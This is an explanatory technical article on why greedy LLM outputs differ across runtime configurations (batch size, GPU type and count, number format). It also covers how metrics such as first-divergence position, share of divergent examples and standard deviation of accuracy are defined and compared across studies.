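# Measuring output divergence across runtime configurations: first-divergence position, share of divergent examples and standard deviation of accuracy

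## Why one prompt can give different outputs on different machines

The same trained large language model can produce different text from the same prompt when it runs on another type of graphics processor (GPU), on four GPUs instead of two, with a larger or smaller batch of requests, in another number format or under other serving software. These conditions make up the runtime configuration. In principle, the same arithmetic on the same prompt gives the same text, and benchmark evaluations often ignore the configuration, as *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out. Three measures describe the effect: the position at which outputs first differ, the share of examples whose outputs differ, and the standard deviation of benchmark accuracy across configurations.

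### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The serving software may then draw a token at random according to these probabilities. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), it always takes the token with the highest score, with no deliberate randomness.

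The software appends each chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next one. If two runs pick different tokens at position 200, their inputs differ from position 201 onward, and nothing in the procedure makes their outputs match again.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly two runs of the same request diverge. The researchers ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, one at a time, then repeated them while other requests shared the GPU. Every output was 512 tokens long. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some outputs matched throughout. After the first mismatch, most requests had almost no matching tokens before the next one. Because the comparison is position by position, one inserted word shifts all later tokens and can make them count as mismatches even if the wording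 is otherwise the same. The result is therefore evidence that the texts diverge quickly after the first mismatch, but it gives little indication of how much their meaning differs.

### Rounded sums depend on their order

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that places the point. They round the result of every addition to the digits available. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, then 1238, which rounds to 1240. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

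Real hardware does this in binary. The relevant formats are FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and FP16 and BF16, which use 16. BF16 gives up precision to cover nearly the same range of magnitudes as FP32. Yuan and colleagues show the effect by summing 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in FP32 and BF16. The FP16 row below follows from the same rounding rule.

| Format | Stored mantissa bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest number | Small terms first, then 1.0 | 0.0016 + 1.0 first, then 0.0027 |
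|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 | 1.0039 | 1.0049 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 | 1.0000 |

In BF16, adding each small term to 1.0 separately leaves the total at 1.0. Adding the small terms together first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1.0 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up. Order can also change the last bits of an FP32 sum, as it does for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, but visible differences are much rarer. However, FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, so most people serve models in 16 bits.

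GPU programs commonly reduce the problem by adding up long sums in FP32 and rounding only the total to BF16. This does not eliminate it, because when the FP32 total is close to the midpoint between two BF16 numbers, a change in its last bit can change which of the two it rounds to. The result then changes by one BF16 step, which is 65,536 times the FP32 step.

### What changes the order

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. A kernel, the program that carries out one such operation on a GPU, has to spread these sums over the GPU's cores.

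Batch size can change how a request's additions are grouped, even though its result doesn't mathematically depend on the other requests in the batch. Servers process several requests together to use the hardware better. A large batch contains enough sums for every core to compute whole ones by itself. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across cores and combine the partial results, a technique known as split-K. A sum that one core would compute as ((a + b) + c) + d then becomes (a + b) + (c + d).

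In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He showed that batch size can change the result of a matrix multiplication. He multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows, including that row, by the same matrix. The two results for the row differed by up to 1,669.25. The gap is so large largely because the test's numbers produce terms of up to a million that mostly cancel, but it is not a bug. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a documentation page for the software library he used, explicitly warns that a batched product need not match the same product computed alone.

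Matrix multiplication is only one of the routes. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, trace several others in current serving software:

- In attention, the operation that relates each token to the text before it, the batch influences how many pieces the kernel cuts the earlier text into.
- In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, the software looks up kernel settings by the number of tokens in the batch.
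- When several GPUs have to combine results, the amount of data in the batch determines which summing algorithm they use.

The number of GPUs matters because of tensor parallelism, the usual way to spread a model over the GPUs of one machine. For some layers, each of C GPUs holds a slice of the input X and a matching slice of the weights W, and the full result is the sum of their partial products:

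XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

A machine with two GPUs combines two partial totals for each entry, and one with four combines four, so the additions are grouped differently. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran the same competition mathematics problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs each time. Splitting a model by layers doesn't cause this regrouping, because each GPU passes finished results to the next and nothing is added across devices.

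The type of GPU also affects how the hardware itself rounds. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, determined by experiment how the matrix units of eleven NVIDIA GPUs round their sums. For 16-bit inputs, the V100 adds 4 products before rounding, the A100 and L40S add 8, and the H100 and B200 add 16. An A100 and an H100 can therefore give results that differ in the last bits even if the software arranges the computation identically. The matrix units of the A100 and L40S behave identically, so when outputs differ between those two GPUs, the pair that Yuan and colleagues compared, the cause must lie elsewhere, probably in the kernels that the software selects for each GPU or in the hardware's approximations of functions such as the exponential.

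Rounding differences leave most token choices unchanged. They change a token only when the leading candidates nearly tie. If the best token has a probability of 99 percent and the runner-up 1 percent, their logits are about 4.6 apart, which is normally too large a gap for rounding to reverse. Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near tie from two runs on the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent; in the other, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. The gap between their logits was about 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would be enough to explain the change. A change in the top-ranked token is called a token flip, and the gap between the two best scores is the token margin, which later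 experiments measured directly.

### Thread scheduling or server load

The older explanation was that GPU parallelism causes these differences. Thousands of threads run at once and finish in an unpredictable order. If a kernel adds each partial result to the total as it arrives (an atomic add), the order of addition varies from run to run. Yuan and colleagues still described the order as "determined by thread scheduling" in June 2025. On that view, even an exact rerun on one machine can give a different output.

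He argued that this misses the main cause. The forward pass, the computation from input tokens to logits, typically contains no atomic adds, because kernel designers can combine partial sums in other ways with little loss of performance. As a check, he multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. A server that received the same set of requests again would also produce the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests. The others affect the server's load, which determines the batch size, and the batch size determines the order of addition. The result therefore looks random to the user, although each step is deterministic. The argument does not depend on GPUs, so Thinking Machines Lab expects the same behaviour from servers with other processors.

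An independent test supports most of this. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, repeated runs on rented GPUs and got bitwise identical results whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernels, tensor parallelism and batch size stayed the same. Two cards of the same model from different cloud providers also gave identical results. The test found atomic adds in one kernel, used for some models with weights compressed to integers, and repeated runs with that kernel diverged. Thread scheduling can therefore change outputs, but this is uncommon in current inference.

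Cankaya also found that changing the batch size does not always change the output. Moving from a batch of four to a batch of five sometimes had no effect because the software used the same order for both. While the model was reading in a prompt, the differences between batch sizes disappeared for prompts above roughly 4,000 tokens. Only the number of neighbouring requests mattered in these tests, not their contents. Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. *DiFR* (2025) notes that when a sub-network accepts a limited number of tokens, other requests can influence which sub-network a given token goes to.

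If the conditions stay fixed, a difference between two configurations is repeatable and can be attributed to those configurations. However, a batch-size setting does not by itself keep the batch fixed. Requests finish at different times and new ones replace them, so the actual batch can vary from step to step and from run to run. According to its *Reproducibility* documentation, vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, has a setting that makes this scheduling repeatable for offline jobs, but for a live server the only remedy is to make the outputs insensitive to the batch.

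He's best-known experiment shows how much a live batch can change a model's outputs. He sampled 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens each. The completions included 80 distinct texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

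These figures come from one prompt and one model, so they don't estimate how often outputs diverge in general. They do show how much the first observed difference depends on the number of runs. Two runs drawn at random would usually still agree at token 103. The 8 outliers can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the other 992 completions split into at least 72 versions later on.

### Batch invariance

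When He repeated the experiment with kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical. The property he had given them is batch invariance: a request's result does not depend, to the last bit, on the other requests in its batch. Xin and colleagues treat the output F as a function of six things: the prompt, the random seed, the model, the deployment (engine, GPU type, number of GPUs and so on), a set of fixed kernel settings, and the state B of the batch. With the first five held fixed, batch invariance requires that

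F(B) = F(B′) for any two batch states B and B′.

The batch state includes the request's position in the batch and any part of its prompt that the server has already processed. Many ordinary kernels have a weaker property called position invariance, which means that the result does not depend on the request's position as long as the batch size stays the same.

To get the stronger property, a kernel must group its additions the same way whatever the load. A standard attention kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250 under one load and into a different number of blocks under another. A batch-invariant kernel can instead fix the block size at 256, which always splits those tokens into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-AI built its V4 models with batch-invariant kernels throughout.

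Elsewhere, batch invariance is usually an option that users have to switch on, because it tends to slow inference. In He's test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of his two batch-invariant versions. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the engine's own batch-invariant mode is still in beta. With standard settings, server load can change final answers too. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, another open-source engine, its answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark.

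Batch invariance is defined for a fixed deployment, so it doesn't guarantee identical outputs when the GPU type or number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues had to design additional kernels, which add numbers in the same tree-structured order within and across GPUs, to keep outputs the same on different numbers of GPUs. Even with its reproducibility settings on, vLLM guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

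## How the three measures are defined and computed

Yuan and colleagues named the three measures. The first-divergence position (Div_Index) and the share of divergent examples (Div_Percent) come from comparing outputs token by token, while the standard deviation of accuracy (Std@Acc) is calculated from benchmark scores alone. Other researchers compute these or similar measures by slightly different rules, which can produce results that differ severalfold for the same outputs.

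### The first token that differs

Take two runs of the same prompt, a and b, and write y_a(t) for the token at position t in the output of run a. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, define the first-divergence position of the two runs as the smallest t at which their tokens differ:

d(a, b) = min { t : y_a(t) ≠ y_b(t) }

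If the outputs are identical, d(a, b) = ∞. Cooper and colleagues count positions from zero, so d is also the number of tokens the outputs share before they first differ. The Feynman completions from He first differed at the 103rd token, so d = 102.

Later differences don't count, because by then the two runs are continuing different texts.

Two outputs can also match at every position they share and still differ because one is longer. Cooper and colleagues therefore set d to ∞ only if the lengths are also equal. They give no value of d for outputs that differ only in length, but the natural choice is the first position that only the longer output has. This case rarely comes up if the software keeps the special token that ends a model's output, since that token differs from the one at the same position in the longer output.

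An infinite d means only that the outputs matched up to the token limit. Yuan and colleagues set this limit at 32,768 tokens for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and 2,048 for the others. A difference at token 5,000 could therefore appear only in the reasoning models.

The share of outputs that differ depends on how many tokens the researchers compare. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's internal activations, compares runs of three small open models in BF16 that differ only in batch size. Two runs disagreed on the first token in 2.05 percent of comparisons and on token 20 in 25.1 percent. Suppose, more simply, that two outputs that have matched so far have a 0.3 percent chance of differing at each new token. Then 26 percent of outputs would differ within 100 tokens, 78 percent within 500 and 95 percent within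 1,000.

The comparison assumes that both runs received exactly the same prompt tokens, which is worth checking. The chat template of Meta's Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' runs spanned two calendar days, the change of date alone caused up to 37.60 percent of prompts to diverge between GPUs, so they fixed the date in the experiments they reported.

### All configurations at once, or pair by pair

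A study with K runtime configurations has K outputs for each prompt, and these form K(K − 1)/2 pairs: 3 pairs for three configurations, 66 for twelve. Yuan and colleagues compare all the outputs at once. Their main text defines Div_Index for "two or more responses", which could mean any pair, but their appendix is clearer: before the Div_Index, all 12 responses have the same token at every position. For example i, this is the earliest difference in any pair:

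T_i = min d_i(a, b) over all pairs of configurations

Comparing every other run with the first is enough to find T_i, because at the first position where the outputs are not all the same, at least one of them must differ from the first run's output. For twelve configurations, this takes 11 comparisons instead of the 66 needed to check every pair.

An example counts as divergent if T_i is finite. If M of the N examples in a benchmark are divergent, then

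share of divergent examples = M / N

mean first-divergence position = (sum of T_i over the M divergent examples) / M

The alternative is to treat every pair as a separate observation:

pair-level divergence rate = (number of pairs with finite d) / (N × K(K − 1)/2)

mean pair position = average of d over the pairs with finite d

Cooper and colleagues mix the two approaches. Like Yuan and colleagues, they calculate the share of divergent examples by counting problems, but they average the first-divergence position over divergent pairs. The two papers' Div_Index figures are therefore different quantities with the same name.

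For Std@Acc, let A_c be the accuracy under configuration c and Ā the mean over all K configurations. Yuan and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by K − 1:

Std@Acc = √( Σ (A_c − Ā)² / (K − 1) )

The standard deviation of accuracy is in percentage points. With only two configurations, it equals the difference between their accuracies divided by √2, so accuracies of 70 and 72 percent give 1.41 points. Some entries in Yuan and colleagues' tables are numbers such as 1.45e-17, which are effectively zero and almost certainly come from rounding in the standard deviation calculation.

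### Four prompts on three configurations

Suppose a benchmark has four prompts, and a researcher runs each under three configurations, giving runs 1, 2 and 3. The outputs for prompt A never diverge. For B, run 3 diverges from the other two at token 40. For C, run 2 diverges from the other two at token 12, and runs 1 and 3 diverge from each other at token 200. For D, run 3 diverges from the other two at token 30, and runs 1 and 2 diverge from each other at token 90.

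| Prompt | d, runs 1 and 2 | d, runs 1 and 3 | d, runs 2 and 3 | T, all three runs | Runs with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | ∞ | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 12 | 200 | 12 | 12 | 1, 3 |
| D | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 2 |

Three of the four prompts diverge, so the share of divergent examples is 75 percent. Their mean first-divergence position is (40 + 12 + 30)/3 = 27.3. Of the 12 pairs, 8 diverge (67 percent), at a mean position of 454/8 = 56.75. The pair mean is about twice the prompt mean because it also includes the later divergences at tokens 90 and 200.

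Each run answers three of the four questions correctly, so every accuracy is 75 percent and Std@Acc is zero. But in run 2, C changes from right to wrong and D from wrong to right, and the two changes cancel in the total.

The pair-level rate can't exceed the share of divergent examples, but it can be far lower. If one of twelve outputs differs from the other eleven, the example counts fully towards the share, while only 11 of its 66 pairs differ. If every example diverged this way, the share would be 100 percent and the pair-level rate 17 percent. Cooper and colleagues prefer the share because a problem that diverges on any pair of GPUs is not reproducible for a user, however many other pairs agree. This reasoning is sound if the user could end up on any of the machines. The pair-level rate is more relevant for someone who wants to know whether a result from one machine will reappear on another.

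Cooper and colleagues ran each problem with three random seeds on the same GPU. Seeds have no intended effect under greedy decoding, so these runs are effectively reruns. The main results table gives differences between GPUs as a percentage of problems, but differences between seeds as a percentage of pairs of runs. Part of the gap between those columns therefore arises because the two are counted differently.

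### Adding a configuration

Adding a configuration to a study keeps all the existing pairs and adds new ones. T_i is then the minimum of a larger set, so it can only fall or stay the same. Examples that had already diverged remain divergent, and others may become divergent.

In the four-prompt example, comparing only runs 1 and 2, C diverges at token 12 and D at token 90, so the share is 50 percent and the mean position is 51. Adding run 3 makes B diverge at token 40 and moves D's first divergence from token 90 to token 30, which gives the 75 percent and 27.3 above. Adding a run can also raise the mean over a benchmark, because newly divergent examples enter it. If B had diverged at token 4,000 instead of 40, the mean would have risen to 1,347, even though no example's first divergence had moved later.

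The share of divergent examples can depend heavily on the number of configurations. If every further run had an independent 10 percent chance of differing from the first, three configurations would give a share of 19 percent and twelve would give 69 percent. Real configurations are not independent, and some add nothing to the share. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's results alone and in batches of different sizes. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same number of token flips and the same spread of numerical changes, which suggests that the software added the numbers in the same order for all three.

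The share of divergent examples depends on both how many configurations a study compares and which ones. Yuan and colleagues combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, for 12 configurations. Their shares are not comparable with those of Cooper and colleagues, who compared three GPU types, each with a single GPU and a batch size of 32. A fairer comparison would recompute the share on matching subsets or use the pair-level rate, which does not automatically rise with the number of pairs.

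Adding a configuration can raise or lower Std@Acc. If two configurations score 70 and 72 percent, the standard deviation is 1.41 points, and adding a third that scores 71 percent lowers it to 1.00. The difference between the best and worst scores, another common summary, stays at 2 points in this example, and adding configurations can never reduce it.

### A fixed reference

Some studies choose one configuration as a reference and compare each of the others with it. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, do this for five inference engines, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. Gond and colleagues use a run that processed one request at a time as their reference.

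This is convenient if one configuration has a special status, for example because developers tested the model on it. It also makes it easy to see which configuration departs from the standard. But averages over the comparisons now depend on the choice of reference. In the four-prompt example:

| Reference | Comparisons that diverge | Mean position |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5 of 8 | 74.4 |
| Run 2 | 5 of 8 | 36.8 |
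| Run 3 | 6 of 8 | 58.7 |

The outputs are the same in all three rows. The reference is not necessarily more accurate than the others, since its arithmetic also involves rounding.

### Examples that never diverge

The mean of 27.3 excludes prompt A, which has no first-divergence position. If A were counted as −1, the mean would be 20.25. If all outputs were 400 tokens long and A were counted at its full length, it would be 120.5. Gond and colleagues use the full-length convention for single requests, so an output that matches the reference throughout has a "first consistent span" of all 512 tokens.

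When no example in a benchmark diverges, Yuan and colleagues report a Div_Index of −1, and Cooper and colleagues print a dash. The dash is safer because a higher Div_Index normally means later divergence, so sorting a column that contains −1 will rank the best possible result as the worst.

Yuan and colleagues describe their Div_Index figures as averages "over the entire dataset", which leaves it unclear how they treat identical outputs in a benchmark where other examples diverge. The reported values are consistent only with averaging over divergent examples. In FP32, one reasoning model diverged on two of the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME'24 (6.67 percent), and its average Div_Index was 13,520. If the other 28 problems had been counted as −1, the average could not have exceeded about 2,200, given the limit of 32,768 tokens. If they had been counted at their full lengths, a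 benchmark without any divergence would show the average output length instead of −1.

A −1 should also go with a share of zero, but two −1 entries for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP32 have shares of 6.67 and 1.80 percent. Unequal output lengths can't explain this, because the reported spread in output length is zero in both cases. Presumably either the −1 or the share is wrong in each case.

Because the mean first-divergence position leaves out identical outputs, it can fall even when outputs diverge later and less often. Suppose that two examples diverge at tokens 20 and 1,000, for a mean of 510. If a more precise number format moves the first example's divergence to token 25 and stops the second from diverging at all, both examples have improved, but the mean drops to 25. Something similar happened in Yuan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of easy programming problems.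 Between FP16 and FP32, the mean position fell from 133.80 to 108.86, while the share of divergent examples fell from 41.76 to 3.85 percent. The mean position is hard to interpret without the share, and when the share is very small, the mean can depend on a single problem, as it does in some of Cooper and colleagues' results.

### Changed texts, answers and grades

Researchers can compare outputs as tokens, text, extracted answers or grades. Each level after the first discards some differences. The same word can be split into tokens in more than one way, so two different token sequences may spell the same text. Two different texts may reach the same answer, and two different wrong answers receive the same grade. If extraction and grading are deterministic, the share of examples that differ therefore cannot rise from one level to the next. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of serving software,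 reordering the same requests changed 29.00 percent of texts, 3.57 percent of extracted answers and 1.72 percent of grades.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measure agreement instead of divergence. Their total agreement rate is the percentage of questions on which all N runs match, either in the raw text (TARr@N) or in the extracted answer (TARa@N). Adding runs can never raise either rate. Subtracting TARr@N from 100 gives the text-level share of divergent examples. They ran each test ten times on hosted models with identical settings, but could not control the services' runtime configuration. On 250 logic puzzles, all ten texts from OpenAI's GPT-4o matched for 36.8 percent of the questions, while all ten answers matched for 99.6 percent. Answer-level rates also depend on the extraction code, and Atil and colleagues caution that much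 of theirs consists of hard-coded rules.

The graded flip rate between two runs is the share of items whose grade differs:

graded flip rate = (items that go from right to wrong + items that go from wrong to right) / N

Both kinds of change add to the graded flip rate, whereas they cancel in the accuracy. In the four-prompt example, the rate is 50 percent between runs 1 and 2, 50 percent between runs 2 and 3, and zero between runs 1 and 3. Across all three pairs of runs, 4 of the 12 item comparisons are flips, but 2 of the 4 items flip at least once, so anyone reporting a graded flip rate also needs to state whether it counts comparisons or items.

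Atil and colleagues' BestAcc and WorstAcc are the item-level version. BestAcc counts a question as right if any run answered it correctly, and WorstAcc only if every run did. Their difference is the share of questions that some runs answered correctly and others didn't. In the example, BestAcc is 100 percent and WorstAcc is 50 percent, although each run scored 75 percent.

Pape and colleagues use a disagreement rate, the share of final predictions that differ from the reference's. Unlike the graded flip rate, it counts changes from one wrong answer to another.

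Atil and colleagues also object to the standard deviation as a summary of accuracy. They ran two models 20 times each on college mathematics questions and found that the scores were far from normally distributed, so they report the median and the difference between the highest and lowest score instead. Std@Acc can still be computed for such scores, but readers can't assume that about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

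### Length, relative position and probability

Yuan and colleagues measure how much output length varies by computing the sample standard deviation of the K lengths for each example, then averaging over all examples. An example with identical outputs contributes zero. A single run that gets stuck repeating itself can greatly increase the standard deviation. If eleven outputs stop at 5,000 tokens and the twelfth continues to the limit of 32,768, the standard deviation is about 8,000. The 9,000-token difference in length that Yuan and colleagues headline is an average of these standard deviations. The gap between the longest and shortest of twelve outputs is always at least 1.9 times their standard deviation, so the average gap must have been larger than 9,000 tokens.

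Pape and colleagues instead subtract the reference's length from each output's length. They average the signed differences to show whether an engine's outputs tend to be longer or shorter than the reference, and average the absolute differences so that longer and shorter outputs don't cancel out.

They also divide the position k of the first mismatch by the length of the longer output:

normalised position = k / max(length of output, length of reference)

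A perfect match scores 1, and a mismatch near the beginning scores close to 0. The average includes perfect matches, so it mixes how often outputs diverge with how early they diverge. In the four-prompt example, comparing runs 1 and 3 gives scores of 1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.075 if the outputs have 400 tokens. These average 0.42, or 0.23 without the perfect match. The score also depends on how long the outputs continue after they diverge. A mismatch at token 200 scores 0.5 if both outputs have 400 tokens, but only 0.1 if one of them has 2,000. Models that write long outputs can therefore score lower than others that diverge at the same token.

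Some researchers also count distinct outputs, as He did in finding 80 versions of the Feynman text. Prompts A to D have one, two, three and three distinct outputs, respectively. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that both this count and the first-divergence position are sensitive to the prompt, model, engine and output length.

Yuan and colleagues measure numerical differences that don't change any token by recording the probability of the top-ranked token at every position before the first divergence, where all configurations still agree on the token. They take the standard deviation of this probability across configurations and average it over positions and examples. They consider this measure more informative than Std@Acc for isolating the effect of one setting, because a token flips only if the top two candidates have nearly equal probabilities, and a flip from "the" to "that"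 may not change the grade.

This measure has a limitation too, because the spread in probability depends on the model's confidence as well as the size of the rounding differences. If only two tokens are plausible, changing the gap between their logits by 0.1 moves the top token's probability by about 2.5 percentage points when they are nearly tied, but by only about 0.1 points when the top token is at 99 percent.

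Cooper and colleagues avoid this by working with the logits. If ℓ₁(t) and ℓ₂(t) are the two highest logits at position t, the token margin g and the numerical shift Δ between configurations a and b are

g(t) = ℓ₁(t) − ℓ₂(t)

Δ(t) = g_a(t) − g_b(t)

A change of configuration flips a token when it shifts the difference between the two leading logits by more than the margin, in the direction that favours the runner-up. This shift is measured only while the two outputs still match.

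The rate of token flips per step has two versions. *MarginGate* (2026), which compares requests processed alone and in batches, counts flips only at "synchronous" positions, those with no earlier difference in the same trial. Each trial can then contribute at most one flip:

flip rate = (number of first differences) / (number of synchronous positions)

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty feed the same fixed text to both runs and compare the top-ranked token at each position. A difference, or flip, doesn't affect the text that follows, so all positions remain comparable and one text can contain several flips. They warn that a flip rate means little unless it is reported with the sequence length and batch size. In one of their tests, running a small model with a batch size of 16 changed the token margin at 54.3 percent of positions in texts of 384 tokens, but at none in texts of 512 tokens.

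## Twelve configurations: how many outputs diverge, and where

Yuan and colleagues designed their experiments to imitate the range of machines on which researchers might run the same benchmark. Each of their 12 runtime configurations used 2 or 4 GPUs, either A100 or L40S, and a batch size of 8, 16 or 32. They ran four models under every configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32, using vLLM with greedy decoding.

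Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, are reasoning models that DeepSeek-AI trained on the outputs of its much larger R1 model. They had an output limit of 32,768 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer more directly and had a limit of 2,048 tokens. The benchmarks were AIME'24, with 30 competition mathematics problems, MATH500, with another 500 mathematics problems, and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The reported percentages are consistent with 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard problems. That makes about 150,000 outputs in total.

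The design has one greedy run per configuration and format, so it has no baseline for how much outputs differ between runs with the same settings. vLLM's scheduling can change the actual batch from one run to the next, so some of the differences might also have appeared in a repeat run.

The figures in this section come from the June 2025 version of the paper. The version presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), has the same headline figures in its abstract.

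### Share and position in three number formats

Each cell below gives the share of divergent examples, with their mean first-divergence position in brackets.

| Benchmark and model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.60% (65) | 86.00% (395) | 5.80% (1,826) |
| MATH500, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% (77) | 87.80% (463) | 6.00% (1,855) |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.20% (104) | 37.60% (268) | 1.80% (−1) |
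| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.60% (38) | 36.00% (285) | 9.20% (1,510) |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100% (35) | 100% (293) | 10.99% (1,143) |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% (47) | 97.25% (328) | 13.19% (1,036) |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.53% (47) | 16.48% (88) | 0% (−1) |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B | 96.15% (54) | 41.76% (134) | 3.85% (109) |

In BF16, R1-Distill-Qwen gave the same output under all 12 configurations for only two of the 500 MATH500 problems. For the other 498, the outputs first differed after 65 tokens on average, only a few sentences into the reasoning. In FP32, the outputs differed for 29 of the 500 problems, and the first difference came much later.

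FP16 delays the first difference in the reasoning models' outputs, but 86 to 100 percent of those outputs still diverge on each benchmark. With FP16, the other two models often finish before a difference appears, so their share of divergent outputs falls to between 16 and 73 percent.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of reasoning models to small gaps between the probabilities of the two leading tokens, but the first-divergence positions under BF16 give little sign that these models diverge sooner. On the hard programming problems, R1-Distill-Qwen diverged on every problem and Qwen2.5 on 95 percent, both at token 44 on average. Across the five benchmarks, the mean position is about 50 tokens for the reasoning models and 54 for the others. The 54-token figure somewhat understates how long outputs stay the same, because it leaves out more outputs that never diverged. Even so, much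 of the difference in the share of divergent examples probably comes from length, because reasoning models write many more tokens and outputs can diverge at any of them.

The effect of switching from BF16 to FP16 is roughly what we would expect from the rounding rules. FP16 stores three more mantissa bits, so its rounding steps are 8 times finer. If near ties of every size are about equally common, token flips should be about 8 times less likely, and the first difference should come about 8 times later. Nearly all of the reasoning models' outputs diverge in both formats, and the first difference comes 5 to 10 times later in FP16, depending on the benchmark. The average spread in the top token's probability across configurations also shrinks about sevenfold, from 0.43 to 0.06 percentage points.

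FP32 fits this pattern less well. Its rounding steps are 8,192 times finer than those of FP16. On the hard programming problems, R1-Distill-Qwen's outputs in FP16 first diverged at token 216 on average. If that position increased by the same factor in FP32, it would be about 1.8 million tokens, and fewer than 2 percent of outputs would diverge within the 32,768-token limit. The actual share was 24.39 percent, but on AIME'24 the same model's FP32 outputs did not diverge on any of the 30 problems.

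This calculation is rough because the chance of a flip varies with the problem and the position in the text, but the gap is large. One possible cause is that some of the arithmetic was less precise than FP32. Cooper and colleagues point out that NVIDIA GPUs typically compute nominally FP32 matrix products in TF32, which rounds the inputs to 10 mantissa bits, unless the software disables it. TF32 was probably not used throughout the model, because Yuan and colleagues found that top-token probabilities hardly varied in FP32.

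### When a better format has an earlier mean

On the easy programming problems, Llama-3.1's outputs first diverge earlier on average in FP32 than in FP16, but the FP32 mean covers only 7 divergent problems, compared with 76 for FP16. On the medium problems, the number of divergent examples falls from 99 in FP16 to 7 in FP32, and their mean first-divergence position falls from 173 to 125 tokens.

Early divergence was also rarer in FP32. At least 38 of the 76 FP16 outputs must have diverged within the first 268 tokens, because at most half of a set of positive numbers can be twice their mean or more. At most 7 FP32 outputs could have diverged that early. Yuan and colleagues say that higher precision produces larger Div_Index values, and these two cases are the only exceptions among the combinations with divergent outputs in both formats. It would be safer to compare the share of examples that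 still match after, say, 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens, which would count every example in every format.

### Figures that don't agree

The main text gives the FP32 share of divergent examples for R1-Distill-Qwen on MATH500 as 2.2 percent (11 problems), while the appendix gives 5.80 percent (29 problems). The reported mean first-divergence position of 1,825.79 is consistent with 29 problems but not with 11. Positions are whole numbers, so their sum must be too. A sum of 52,948 divided by 29 rounds to the reported mean, but no whole number divided by 11 does.

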